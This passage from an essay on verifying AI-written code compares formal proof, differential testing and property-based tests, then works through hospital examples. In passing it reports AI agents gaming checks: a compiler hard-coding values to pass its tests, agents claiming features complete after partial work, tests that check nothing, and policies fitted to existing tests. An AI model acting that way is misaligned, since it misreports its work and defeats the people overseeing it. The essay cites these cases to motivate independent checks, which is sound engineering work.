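| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs in Lean | Validator | 4 |
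| Differential testing | Authorizer, including the code that evaluates policies | 6 |
| Differential testing | Validator | 4 |
| Property-based tests | Parser | 6 |
| Property-based tests | Formatter, which lays out policies neatly | 2 |
| Property-based tests | Validator | 3 |

These counts can't be used to rank the methods, because the team applied them to different code. One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which random testing had almost no chance of generating. But eight of the 21 bugs found by testing were in the parser and formatter, which had no model, so the team couldn't prove anything about them.

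Differential testing also exposed mistakes in the model, which wrongly rejected one valid way of writing an internet address. In another case, the model and the Rust program gave different lengths for the same text, because there are several ways to count characters. The team decided the feature would confuse users and dropped it.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce. Three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators weren't designed to produce. The other three were in functions that the tests never called. Running the same tests for longer would have done little to find the last six.

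Amazon has since extended the method. Pant reports that it runs about 100 million differential tests every night and releases no version until the model and the Rust program agree. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes verified software for analysing policies, for example to check whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. Writing the shared components took 158 hours and proving them correct took 505, but building and proving five analyses on top of them took one working day. AWS runs a Rust version in production and compares it daily with the Lean version.

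The team also changed proof tools. It wrote its first models in Dafny, which Shah says suited basic properties better than the deeper proof about the validator. Torlak reports that an early attempt to verify the analysis software in Dafny took about 8,000 lines of fragile proof to cover only part of the language.

In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues decided against proving the Rust code itself correct because the available tools couldn't handle enough of the language. That may have changed. According to slides from Lean FRO, developers were using Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean, by June 2026 to verify Rust code as engineers had written it. A team starting now could try to prove what Cedar's team tests, although the VeriContest programs show that some Rust code still needs rewriting first.

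### Proof or property-based tests as the default

Cedar's developers had the resources for both proofs and extensive testing. A team with resources for only one must choose, and two prominent toolmakers lean toward different methods. De Moura, who leads the development of Lean, argues that AI-written software needs proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the property-based testing library Hypothesis, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

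De Moura's best argument is that a sufficiently adversarial AI system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without doing the job. His example is a C compiler written by Anthropic's AI agents, which contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. A proof covers every input, so hard-coding results for the tested inputs doesn't help. He also mentions encryption code whose running time depends on the secret key. Its outputs are all correct, so a test that compares outputs would never reveal that the running time leaks information about the key.

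Hatfield-Dodds says formal methods face a substantial difficulty in each of the gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and the real world. A property-based test skips the specification and checks a property directly on the code that will run. This should usually take less effort, since nobody has to write a full specification or a proof, though he doesn't claim that in the talk.

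De Moura concedes that property-based testing would probably catch the compiler's hard-coded values, but argues that it still provides only confidence, which is hard to measure. The Cedar validator that ran forever supports his argument. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a guarantee about a model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. The bugs in Cedar's parser and formatter are evidence for this, since a proof about the Lean model could not have found them.

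The disagreement is narrower than the talk's title suggests. Hatfield-Dodds mainly criticises claims that formal verification could make AI systems themselves safe, for example through proofs about a model's billions of weights. He is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, and de Moura calls testing and proof complementary.

Recent experiments support parts of both positions. For *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every test were still flawed. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85% to 95%. But when the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit, and other figures in the paper imply that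 fewer than half did. The researchers also wrote the correct specifications using the developers' own fixes, which a team with new code wouldn't have.

The evidence for property-based tests is mixed too. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) cites a study of 40 Python projects in which each property-based test killed about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. But in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), AI-written property tests did no better than ordinary tests written from a detailed specification. Two of the 15 sets of properties also rejected a correct program for reading Roman numerals, because they required an error for "IIII".

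A team that starts with property-based tests can move to proof later. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,413 property-based tests from real Python projects and automatically translated 35% of them into Lean specifications. Property-based tests can also reveal a bad specification before anyone attempts a proof. The blog *Proofs and Intuitions* (2026) reports that these tests were surprisingly better than symbolic methods at detecting problems in AI-written Lean specifications.

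Property-based tests therefore look like the better starting point for most AI-written code. Proof is worth adding where the critical part is small, its requirement is exact, and a single rare input could do serious harm.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Separate the part that can do serious harm from everything else, and make it as small as possible. Cedar helps with this by keeping access rules out of an application's code, so a team can check the rules without checking the whole application.
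2. Write down the rules for that part in plain language, including what happens when a verifier rejects an output.
3. Choose the weakest tool that meets the tolerated error rate. If a few thousand representative tests can demonstrate that rate, nobody needs a proof. If an attacker chooses the inputs, no number of random tests is enough.
4. Add a tool that fails differently. To find one, ask which single mistake would get past both. A proof and a set of tests based on the same misread requirement would both accept the wrong program. Tests that an AI system writes while looking at its own code have a similar weakness, as in the study by Hamidi and colleagues.
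5. Name the person who signs the specification, and don't let the AI system change it afterwards. Pant's version is that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof".

The fourth step matters more as programs grow. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that declared a feature complete after writing only part of it. Some of the agents' tests checked that a program accepted an option but not that the option did anything. For the larger programs, the researchers relied more on evidence that didn't come from the agent, such as the original projects' tests and realistic workloads.

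The team should also test whether its checks catch mutants, which are copies of the code with small deliberate errors. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes this step as especially important if the same agent wrote the code and the tests.

### When an extra tool pays for itself

The tolerated error rate sets the minimum amount of checking, and a break-even calculation can show whether more would be worthwhile. In this invented example, a program runs a million times a year. If its code is wrong, one run in 10,000 causes harm, and each harmful run costs $50,000. Wrong code would therefore cause 100 harmful runs a year and cost $5 million.

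Suppose the team's tests leave a 2.6% chance that the accepted code is wrong, as in the earlier example of server configurations, and a second tool would reduce this to 0.3%. On average, the second tool saves

(0.026 − 0.003) × 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × $50,000 = $115,000 a year

It is worth using if its total cost, including expert review and upkeep, is less than that. With 10,000 uses a year, the saving falls to $1,150, enough to pay for about 22 hours of a test engineer's time at the $52 an hour quoted earlier.

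A starting figure of 2.6% is realistic for some kinds of code. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that an AI agent found 589 accepted but faulty programs among the 20,375 it audited, or 2.9%. Combining five such audits raised the total to at least 906, or 4.4%.

The 0.3% is harder to defend, because a proof can't remove faults that come from misreading the requirement. If those account for 1 of the 2.6 percentage points, a proof saves at most $80,000 a year. The calculation also assumes wrong code stays in use all year. If users noticed the harm and stopped the program within a month, the second tool would save less than $10,000.

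Outcomes also vary widely around the average. For about 98 programs in 100, the second tool doesn't change the harm, and for the other two or so it prevents $5 million of harm a year. An organisation that couldn't survive such a loss might reasonably pay more than $115,000 to avoid it.

### The dose function

With a pharmacist reviewing each dose, the hospital's limit was one wrong dose in 10,000 calls. The critical part is already small, since the function takes three numbers and returns one. Its rules are the three conditions on the dose, plus two that came from the pharmacist's review: the weight must be above 0, and any product below 5 mg goes to a pharmacist.

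The script that checks every allowed input is the simplest tool that meets the limit, and it runs in about half a minute even with weights up to 300 kg. It would reject the AI system's original function almost immediately. A runtime check withholds the dose if an input is outside the allowed ranges or the result breaks a rule.

The hospital doesn't need a proof yet, but it might if the requirement grows. Adding the patient's age (120 values) and a kidney reading (200 values) would make the script take more than eight days to run, and a proof in Dafny would then be the better choice.

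If the three conditions are wrong, the script and the runtime check will both accept wrong doses. The second tool is therefore a set of about ten tests, including one with a cap of 398 mg. A pharmacist works out the correct dose for each test from the original requirement before anyone runs the code. The hospital runs these tests on the infusion pump as well, and a nurse repeats the reference-weight test whenever the ward replaces its scale. The chief pharmacist signs the rules and a table of the doses they imply.

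If the runtime check ever withholds a dose for an input within the ranges, the program on the ward is behaving differently from the one the script checked. If pharmacists keep changing doses that obey the rules, the rules are probably wrong. At 50,000 calls a year, the limit allows five wrong doses, of which the pharmacists would stop four or five. If they correct ten doses in a year, the true error rate is probably above the limit. A low number of corrections doesn't show that the function is right, because pharmacists would probably miss small errors.

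### An AI agent's change to a network access rule

Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to let a supplier's laptop reach the server that updates the infusion pumps. The agent writes a firewall rule that also lets the laptop reach every pump. A tester who tries the laptop would find that it can reach the server and might approve the change.

Random tests can't provide a useful error rate here, because an attacker will search for the one connection that gets through. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces formal verification for policies written in its CEL language, adds that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests and then fail badly in production. The weakest adequate tool is a solver that searches all possible connections. This can be fast, and in Torlak's measurements on eight example applications of Cedar, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to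 solve.

The solver needs a target to check the new rules against. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds such targets for access policies from "ceilings", which limit what a policy may allow, and "floors", which state what it must allow. For the hospital, one ceiling is that no guest device can reach a pump, and one floor is that every ward computer can reach its own pumps. Without floors, the agent could satisfy every ceiling by blocking all traffic. The solver also looks for any connection that the new rules allow and the old ones blocked. For this request, the only such connection should be from the laptop to the update server. If a check fails, the agent receives the counterexample and tries again, but it can't edit the target.

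Vatsa and colleagues tested their method on 200 access requirements. Its policies allowed exactly the intended requests in 89.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Of the 197 policies the method completed, 19 (nearly 10%) passed their checks but still differed from the intended policy. In those cases, the target must have been wrong or too loose.

The names in a target can be wrong too. In one of their examples, members of a band may download the band's tracks. If the system stores "band member" as a role, members of any band can download them, and no later check can detect the mistake. The hospital's equivalent would be a device group called "pumps" that leaves out the pumps on a new ward. A network engineer should therefore sign the floors, the ceilings and the device groups, and approve any newly allowed traffic.

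The solver checks only the rules, so the second tool is a live test of the network. After each change, a script tries to reach a pump from the guest network and from a ward computer, and restores the old rules if either result is wrong.

The hospital will know that these checks were inadequate if monitoring records a connection that a ceiling forbids, or if a pump loses contact after an approved change. An engineer who approves everything is harder to notice, but the hospital can check for this by occasionally submitting a change, on a test network, that opens one port too many.

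### An AI-written discharge summary

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. A mistake in the list of medicines could do serious harm, and the best protection is to have an ordinary program copy the medicines, doses and allergies from the patient's record, so that the AI system writes only the account of the stay.

Constraint checks can verify part of that account. Every date and test result in it must match the record, and any medicine it mentions must have the same dose as in the list. Every test the record lists as awaiting a result must also appear in the account. Proof is of almost no use here, except for calculations such as the dose function.

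The hospital can also test the AI system before relying on it. Suppose doctors compare 300 drafts from past admissions with the full notes and find no serious errors. By the 3/n bound, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 200 a year in a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients. That is too many, so the discharging doctor must read and sign every summary. She is responsible for whatever the rules can't check, such as the diagnosis, the reasons for changing a treatment and the plan for follow-up. The medical director signs the rules.

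A second AI model is a poor substitute for the doctor. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), models reviewed code that broke the conventions of a particular field, such as a tax calculation that used a flat rate instead of tax brackets. When the conventions weren't written down, the models caught between none and all of the bugs, depending on the model and how specialised the convention was. All five reviews of one faulty function raised an unrelated concern and called the code correct. These bugs were in programs, but a model is probably no better at guessing a hospital's unwritten conventions. If the conventions are written down, it could still help by pointing the doctor to doubtful sentences.

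The doctor's attention is the weakest part of this arrangement, because she may sign many summaries a day and most will be fine. The hospital can measure it by planting known errors in a few drafts and making sure none of them is sent out. If doctors sign many of these drafts, their review isn't protecting patients. Calls from family doctors about contradictions would also suggest that the arrangement is failing, as would staff bypassing the automatic checks because they reject too many good drafts. If careful correction takes as long as writing the summary from scratch, the hospital has no reason to use the AI system for this task.
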